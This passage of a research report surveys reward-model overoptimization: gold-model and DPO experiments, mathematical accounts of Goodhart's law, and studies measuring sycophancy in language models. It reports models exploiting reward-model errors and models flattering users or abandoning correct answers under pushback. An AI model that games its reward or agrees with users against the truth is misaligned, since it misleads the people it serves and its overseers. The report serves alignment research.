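One riddle is weak evidence, and gold scores for single questions vary much more than the averages do. But it illustrates the method's main limit, which is that the gold model is not a human being and its errors become part of the standard used to measure the proxies. If a policy had learned to fool the gold model, the experiment would have recorded an improvement. The experiment covers only reward-model error and leaves out rater error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, citing raters who choose answers that only appear to do what they asked.

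Real raters could also be harder to predict than the gold-model set-up implies. The gold model's scores are always consistent, unlike people's. It also belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies, so they may share some of its mistakes, and shared mistakes don't show up as overoptimization.

Using human raters would remove these difficulties but leave rater error unmeasured. Stiennon and colleagues used human raters, so their curve measures rater approval. If a policy had learned to write summaries with errors that raters overlooked, the curve would have gone up.

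### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. They use methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy straight to the raters' choices. DPO takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty, and reverses it to give the score that a policy implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

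The constant cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another can be written entirely in terms of the policy. Developers then fit the policy to the comparisons as they would fit a reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate score for training to push up. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which penalise wrong predictions differently. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 then judged the policies' summaries against summaries written by people.

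The policies' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, policies often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition was not the cause.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as $d$ increases, but they don't show which of these two formulas describes it better.

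In this experiment, the smallest policies drifted furthest and their true scores began to fall almost at once, while the largest policies, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This can be consistent with the finding that larger policies overoptimize as much as smaller ones. With DPO and its relatives, the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization.

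Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two answers, with each preferred once. A policy fits these data best when it gives those two answers equal probability. It can give each of them 50%, or it can give each 0.5% and put the other 99% on the third answer, which no rater has seen. Real prompts have vastly more unseen answers than seen ones. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three training methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

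Excessive length was part of the decline, but correcting for it did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The researchers also found no warning sign in the training statistics. Among policies of the same size, how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted preferences had little to do with the quality of its summaries. A developer using DPO would therefore still need someone to judge the output. In this study the judge was GPT-4, so the curves again measure a model's approval.

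### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they had no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They consider a dataset of $M$ comparisons and a policy that may drift at most $K$ nats from its start. The gain in the true score then grows roughly as

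$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities, the data or the drift produced by optimisation, limits the gain, so increasing only the larger one does not help.

The result comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes some fraction $p$ of the responses suitable. The comparisons cover pairs of responses that someone picked without knowing the rewards, and the starting policy knows nothing about the rewards either. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more, on average, than

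$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate ceilings. For the ceiling from drift, they use a standard inequality from information theory that limits how much an average can change when a policy moves $K$ nats. With rewards on a bell curve it gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Since $\sqrt{K}$ is just $d$, this ceiling rises in a straight line with $d$, as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve does before it bends.

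The amount of comparison data limits how high the true score can rise. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ responses. The data give the policy no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At most about $2pM$ of the responses in the data suit the prompt. Even if the policy always found the best of these, its score would be the highest of $2pM$ draws from a bell curve, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of $2pM$.

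These ceilings are not far too high, because one dataset nearly reaches them. It is built by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks all the responses. When $M$ and $K$ are large, picking the best suitable response from random subsets of this ranking comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, though it may take more comparisons.

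The maximum gain grows slowly with more data. If every response suited the prompt, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much labelling. The drift worth allowing also grows slowly, as $\log(pM)$, so a developer would have to square the number of usable comparisons to justify twice as many nats of drift.

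Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of OpenAI's. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They built the comparisons from 1,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots on LMArena, with 300 pairs of answers for each prompt, and increased the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any $n$ up to 8,192.

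With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the favoured formula. The fits of these two formulas were distinguishable for the larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. Each comparison used only ten proxies. The experiment gives good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

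The rewards in the experiment did not follow a bell curve, at least for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the slow growth does not seem to depend on the assumption that they do. However, the researchers approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 answers instead of training a policy, and reweighting can't produce an answer that the starting policy didn't give. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy and give answers that expose reward-model errors not found in any such sample.

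The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a fall. In its construction, the proxy's score for a response is the response's expected gold reward, given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average gold score. Once optimisation has used all the information in the comparisons, continuing it neither raises nor lowers the gold score. The falls that Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured therefore require a reward model that rates some answers higher than its data justify, and a search that finds those answers.

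## Why the true score falls: the mathematical explanations

The simplest account of a flawed reward model, the one behind regressional Goodhart, treats the proxy score as the true score plus a random error. This account cannot produce the falls in true score that Stiennon and colleagues measured with human raters and Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a short proof that the true score keeps rising if the errors are well behaved.

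### What ordinary noise cannot do

Let $X$ be an answer's true score and $Z$ the error in its proxy score, so that the proxy score is $X+Z$. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero. If they also have the same variance, they are interchangeable, so among answers with a proxy score of $c$, the true score and the error each average $c/2$.

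For unequal variances, split the true score into a fixed share of the proxy score and a remainder $W$:

$$X = \lambda\,(X+Z) + W, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The covariance between $W$ and the proxy score is $(1-\lambda)\mathrm{Var}(X)-\lambda\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, which is zero for this choice of $\lambda$. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the proxy score therefore tells us nothing about $W$, which averages zero, and

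$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \lambda c.$$

The expected true score rises in a straight line with the proxy score. If the error has four times the variance of the true score, only a fifth of each proxy gain is real, but that fraction stays the same however hard the proxy is optimised. This is a standard statistical result, and Gao and colleagues prove an approximate version for small, bounded errors that don't follow a bell curve.

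Gold scores did fall in the experiments, so either the errors break these assumptions or something besides selected noise lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly the second, and they match the two constants in their formulas to variants of Goodhart's law. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the proxy gains 1.5 points per unit of $d$ while $\alpha$, which sets the initial rise of the gold score, is 1. They would attribute the difference of half a point per unit to regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$, which bends the gold curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers fall outside the range of text the reward model was trained on. On this view, $\beta$ is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust to unfamiliar text.

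That reading is plausible, but no experiment in the paper distinguishes between the Goodhart variants. For example, $\alpha$ could reflect causal as well as regressional Goodhart. The reading also doesn't explain why a reward model would overrate unfamiliar answers in general, rather than overrate some and underrate others.

### What the proxy leaves out

One explanation is that the proxy omits something people care about, which optimisation then reduces. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true score is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement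 quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and then shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true score rises while the neglected goods are plentiful, then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve for this example, and Gao and colleagues note that such curves closely resemble their own. A 48-token limit on summaries imposes a similar constraint, since words used for what the reward model measures leave less room for what it doesn't.

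Their main theorem applies to any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute. It assumes that more of every attribute is better, that resources are limited, and that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true score below any given level, whatever the algorithm. In the example above, the loss stops at 14.1 because cutting diversity below zero frees no more attention. The loss can be unlimited only if further cuts keep freeing resources.

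A separate theorem explains the early rise in the true score. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently add most to the true score per unit of resource, and the optimiser wastes no resources, then small increases in the proxy also raise the true score. Together the theorems predict that the true score will rise and then fall, but not where it will peak or how steeply it will rise and fall.

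Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented this work in 2020, the same year as Stiennon and colleagues' curve and two years before the gold-model experiments. Of the accounts in this section, theirs has the best claim to having predicted the curve's shape. They took the idea from the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover every eventuality. They call the optimiser a robot, but it has no beliefs, and the proof requires only that something maximises the proxy. By the test set out earlier, their account is therefore economics and optimisation theory, not agent theory.

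In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues studied "unhackable" proxies, for which a higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, this condition is very restrictive. Except in trivial cases, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The preprint appeared a month before that of Gao and colleagues. The result implies that almost any imperfect proxy can be increased in some way that lowers the true reward, but it doesn't show that training will do this, and it gives no curve for how the true reward changes with optimization.

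In 2023, after experiments had measured the fall in the true score, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for it, which Aouad and colleagues also summarise. A policy can be described by how often it leads to each situation and takes each action there. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Raising a reward means moving the policy through this solid in a fixed direction until it reaches a face. To raise the reward further, the policy then has to move along that face.

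An example with two variables illustrates this. Let the proxy be $x + y/2$ and the true score $x - y/2$, and suppose $x$ cannot exceed 1. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of $x$ for each unit of $y$, so at first the true score rises too. Once $x$ reaches 1, only $y$ can grow, and every further gain in the proxy lowers the true score. This account and the work on unhackable proxies both come from reinforcement-learning theory, which this report counts as machine-learning theory.

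### Errors with heavy tails

Noise could also cause a fall if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Financial returns behave this way, unlike heights. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective.

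Suppose training raises the average proxy score by a point or so by making answers with an error of at least $t$ more common. Such answers need to make up about $1/t$ of the total. The KL cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

| Size of error ($t$) | Share of answers needed | KL cost if errors follow a bell curve | KL cost if errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
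| 10 | 1 in 10 | 5.0 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 nats | 0.013 nats |

If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, relying on extreme errors requires an impractically large KL divergence from the starting policy. Making moderately high scores more common requires much less, about half a nat per point, and part of that gain is a real improvement in the true score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, more extreme errors require less divergence to exploit. A policy can answer normally 999 times in 1,000, get a huge score on the remaining answer, and barely diverge from the starting policy.

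Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true score has a light tail, those policies are no better than the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true score only falls back to its starting level. If the proxy's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true score, the true score grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound.

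The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist near the starting policy, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case the true score may still improve. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on the KL penalty, but it does not predict how the true score will change during training.

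El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, do obtain a curve. They also define the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and study what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes stricter. In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. The figures below use an error that is never smaller than 0.01 and exceeds any larger value $x$ with probability $(0.01/x)^3$. For comparison, the last column uses exponential errors averaging 0.01, which have a light tail.

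| Keep answers measuring at least | Share kept (heavy tail) | Average goal (heavy tail) | Average goal (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Over all answers, the heavy-tailed measure correlates with the goal at more than 0.999, yet strict enough selection on it destroys nearly all the gain. The goal never exceeds 1, so even a perfect answer needs an error of 0.5 to measure 1.5, while a worthless one needs an error of 1.5. Under the power law, the larger error is only 27 times rarer, so worthless answers are regularly selected. Under the exponential curve, it is about $10^{43}$ times rarer, so almost every selected answer is nearly perfect.

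El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the light-tailed result "weak Goodhart" because further optimisation is useless, and the heavy-tailed result "strong Goodhart" because further optimisation is harmful. The heavy-tailed curve rises and then falls, which is the right general shape. But it falls only to 0.5, the average without selection, so it could not explain a policy that ends up worse than it started.

Whether these explanations account for the measured falls depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot version of Llama 7B roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search found a string that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but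 the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from the original chatbot by about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. Still, the evidence from these two models counts against heavy tails as the main cause of overoptimization. Both theories also came after the gold-model experiments. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it mentioned YouTube, but they don't date the earlier draft. Their results and those of Kwa and colleagues are statistical and apply to any noisy measure.

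### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the answer's quality, though the theorem about the KL penalty does not. That assumption is doubtful for a reward model, whose errors are probably largest on strange text, which also tends to be bad. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse answers. Strict enough selection then picks worse and worse answers without limit, because the worst ones have the best chance of an enormous error in their favor. Unlike independent noise, these errors can push the true score far below where it started.

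Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence more closely, and begin with normal variables. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the average goal among answers measuring more than a high threshold $m$ is roughly

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

so it still rises as selection tightens. They call this benign Goodhart. Among the very top answers the measure has almost no correlation with the goal, but the goal keeps rising anyway. Dependence alone therefore doesn't rescue the simple noise model. With jointly normal variables the average goal is always a straight line in the measure, which may slope up or down but cannot turn.

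Their second example combines dependence with a heavy tail. The goal is never negative, and large errors tend to occur where it is small. Under strict selection, the goal shrinks towards zero, its worst possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi define strong Goodhart by this outcome, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined it by a negative correlation among the top answers, so the two papers can classify the same case differently.

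Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example. The average goal is proportional to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ is now the exponent of the power law and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the goal by 4 if $b=3$ and by 16 if $b=5$. How errors relate to quality can therefore matter as much as how large they get, and nobody can determine that relationship from a reward model's scores alone. This work is also statistical, and it came three years after the gold-model curves.

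### Searching a very large space of outcomes

A more ambitious theory concerns systems far more capable than those in the experiments. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy earns the most proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

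They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot running an untrained network falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it, and few such arrangements would suit people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$ set between these two levels. Their theorem then gives a minimum number of bits for a safe proxy:

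$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right].$$

Here $b$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward, and $p$ is the highest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, since any one of them may be out of the agent's reach.

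With $v=0.5$, $b=0.01$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 35 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other's, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, where $p$ becomes the chance of reaching any member of a cluster. They argue that a whole cluster may be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. But if the agent could reach a given cluster half the time, the bound in the example would drop to less than 5 bits. The bound is similarly small for answers to one fixed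 prompt, because a language model can produce any text and $p$ is close to 1. It is large only when outcomes depend heavily on things the agent does not control.

A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, says that there is always some proxy and some strength of KL penalty for which the agent does better than it would with no information, however few bits the designer can convey. Mild optimisation can therefore help where full optimisation is catastrophic. This agrees with the direction of the measured curves, but the theorem gives no formula and doesn't cover every proxy. It also came more than three years after the gold-model measurements.

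Of these accounts, this one comes closest to agent theory. Its proof uses information theory, but its conclusion depends on an idealised agent that knows its world and maximises an objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that language models usually run with fixed weights after training that stopped early, and that by then the models are not explicitly maximising anything. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

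Marklund and colleagues' model suggests why Aouad and colleagues, who use a similar set-up, can prove that the gain has a ceiling without predicting a fall. Aouad and colleagues' starting policy is no better than a random choice among suitable responses, so moving away from it loses nothing. Marklund and colleagues assume a starting point that is already much better than most of what a powerful optimiser could reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender likewise starts with plenty of diversity and well-being that it was never rewarded for.

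A language model's starting policy is in the same position, because it already writes fluent, correctly spelt English. Raters who compare two of its summaries rarely have to choose between good spelling and bad, so the reward model learns little about spelling from their choices. That would explain how a policy trained too hard on those choices could write "postponees" without losing reward.

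## Sycophancy: how raters' liking for agreement enters the model

The misspelt summaries were a reward-model error, because raters rejected them on sight. Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user instead of answering accurately or with sound judgment, can come from the raters' own preferences. If they like agreement, even an accurate reward model will reward it. Cotra warned of this in 2021, four years before OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

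Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the first large measurement of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write short biographies of invented users, and put each biography before a multiple-choice question on politics, philosophy or language research. The questions have no agreed answer, so they counted how often a model chose the option the user would choose. Larger models did so more often, and those with 52 billion parameters matched the user on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research.

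A thousand steps of feedback training changed these rates by less than five percentage points, even though the reward model scored agreeing answers higher. Models without any feedback training agreed about as often. Perez and colleagues suggested that this agreement might come from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. On this evidence, raters' liking for agreement might not matter much.

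### What raters and reward models preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, mostly on questions with a known answer. When they replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for LLaMA 2). The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, one assistant discussed it as Plath's, though it could name the right poet when asked.

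To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic used to train its assistants. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds that a rater prefers an answer. This model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

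No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The raters in this dataset had written the prompts, so an answer that matched the user's views usually matched the rater's too. The data therefore don't show whether raters preferred these answers because they liked being supported or because they believed the answers were right.

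In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The bare correction also gave no reasons, so some of the 95% may reflect a preference for detail.

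Sharma and colleagues also showed each pair of endorsement and explained correction to five crowd-workers, who could not look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so they had no belief of their own to defend unless they shared it. Their errors seem to come more from failing to recognise a well-written falsehood than from wanting agreement.

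Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, using up to 32 draws from a version of Claude 1.3, reduced how often responses gave in to a suggested answer or repeated a poem's misattribution. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the poem errors increased, as did biased feedback on arguments. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

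The reward model was still a poor defence against sycophancy. The researchers told a model to agree with users and drew 4,096 answers for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, no answer was truthful in about 25% of cases, so even a perfect judge of truth would have selected a sycophantic one. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer in about 75% of cases, which means that in roughly half of all cases it did so even though a truthful answer was available.

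### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a prompt containing a false claim, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the claim and 0 if it doesn't. In their notation, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, so its share of agreeing answers is $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the starting share, $\mathbb{E}[A]$, gives

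$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the averages are all taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement grows exactly when it covaries with the exponentially weighted reward.

Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the claim. At $\beta=1$, agreeing answers are weighted by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, and their share rises to $0.3\times1.65/(0.3\times1.65+0.7)$, or about 41%. At $\beta=4$, the weight is $e^{2}\approx7.4$ and the share is about 76%. If agreeing answers scored 0.5 lower instead, the same pressure of $\beta=4$ would cut their share to about 5%.

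| Agreement at the start | Scores 0.5 higher, $\beta=1$ | Scores 0.5 higher, $\beta=4$ | Scores 0.5 lower, $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 5% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 55% |

The starting share matters because a model that nearly always corrects the user, or nearly always agrees, leaves little variation for the reward to act on. If a model already agrees 90% of the time, its agreement rate rises by only 4 percentage points at $\beta=1$, even though the reward favours agreement. This may be one reason feedback training barely changed the rates Perez and colleagues measured.

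Under the same formula, the effect can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreeing answers all score 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very highly. If one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, corrections average 0.3, and mild optimisation at $\beta=0.5$ raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At $\beta=2$, the corrections that score 3 make up most of the answers, and agreement falls to 7%. If the scores for agreement and correction were swapped, a few extremely persuasive endorsements could make strong optimisation harmful after mild optimisation had helped. Average scores therefore predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

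The gap in average scores comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing and a correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these pairs. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing agreement 62% of the time. A slight bias among raters can become a large one in the model. For example, a 56% preference, the most that any one feature produced in Sharma and colleagues' data, would raise agreement from 30% to 53% at $\beta=4$.

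The formula averages log-odds rather than counting wins, so agreement can win most comparisons without producing the gap. Suppose that of every 20 agreeing answers, 19 each win 60% of their comparisons, but the twentieth is so offensive that it wins only once in 10,000. Agreement still wins 57% of comparisons overall, yet agreeing answers score slightly lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when people judge answers to their own prompts, since raters who share the user's misconception will reward it as true, but they did not test this. Their theorems come from statistics and machine-learning theory rather than agent theory, and explain a failure that Perez and Sharma had already measured.

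### Measuring the tilt, and a penalty for agreement

The theory does not establish how often real reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested three public ones, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. One prompt asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar across all three model sizes.

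The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the two instructions may have changed the answers' tone and length as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for either. One of three prompts they describe as randomly sampled asks for the model's favourite colour, and a user can hardly hold a false belief on that question.

The prediction about direction held up better. The researchers divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that didn't, and applied best-of-$n$ to a different model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This could explain the mixed results for Claude, if its reward model scored agreement higher on some tasks and correction higher on others. The model was also more sycophantic after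 reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

They also derive a correction to the reward. On prompts with a false claim, it subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0]}\right\}.$$

When agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 at every $\beta$, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. When the reward already favours correction strongly enough, the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that the policy trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the training taught.

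The penalty has a modest aim, since it allows a model that starts out agreeing with falsehoods 30% of the time to continue at that rate. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through selective framing, and someone who knows which claims are false. Training against a flawed detector would reward answers whose agreement it misses, so the detector would become another proxy subject to overoptimization. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

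### Are untuned models already sycophantic?

The amplification theorem takes the starting policy as given, and Shapira and colleagues' comparison began with a model already trained to follow instructions. Researchers separately dispute whether sycophancy exists before any such training. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reported it in untuned versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters, and found that training on instructions increased it. Their findings supported those of Perez and colleagues.

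By contrast, another 2023 test found little sycophancy in OpenAI's untuned models. On the language-research questions, they sided with the user about 53–57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Larger models were no more sycophantic, and only some later models trained on instructions clearly tended to agree with the user. Changing how the test scored answers made little difference, and nobody has fully explained why models from different companies behaved so differently.

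The strongest evidence against sycophancy in untuned models comes from Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They compared untuned and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often a model answered a question correctly on its own but switched to a wrong answer when the prompt included a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion or a faked earlier answer. The untuned Llama 3.1 switched 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. For four of the five models, the untuned version switched 0.2–4% as often as the tuned one.

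The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose untuned version gave way 5,580 times, against about 3,680 after tuning. Its developers had used tuned models to filter its first training data and to write some of it, so the untuned version may have learned to give way from that data. The totals also cover seven kinds of cue, most of them unrelated to pleasing a user. They are counts rather than rates, so an untuned model that answered fewer plain questions correctly had fewer right answers to give up.

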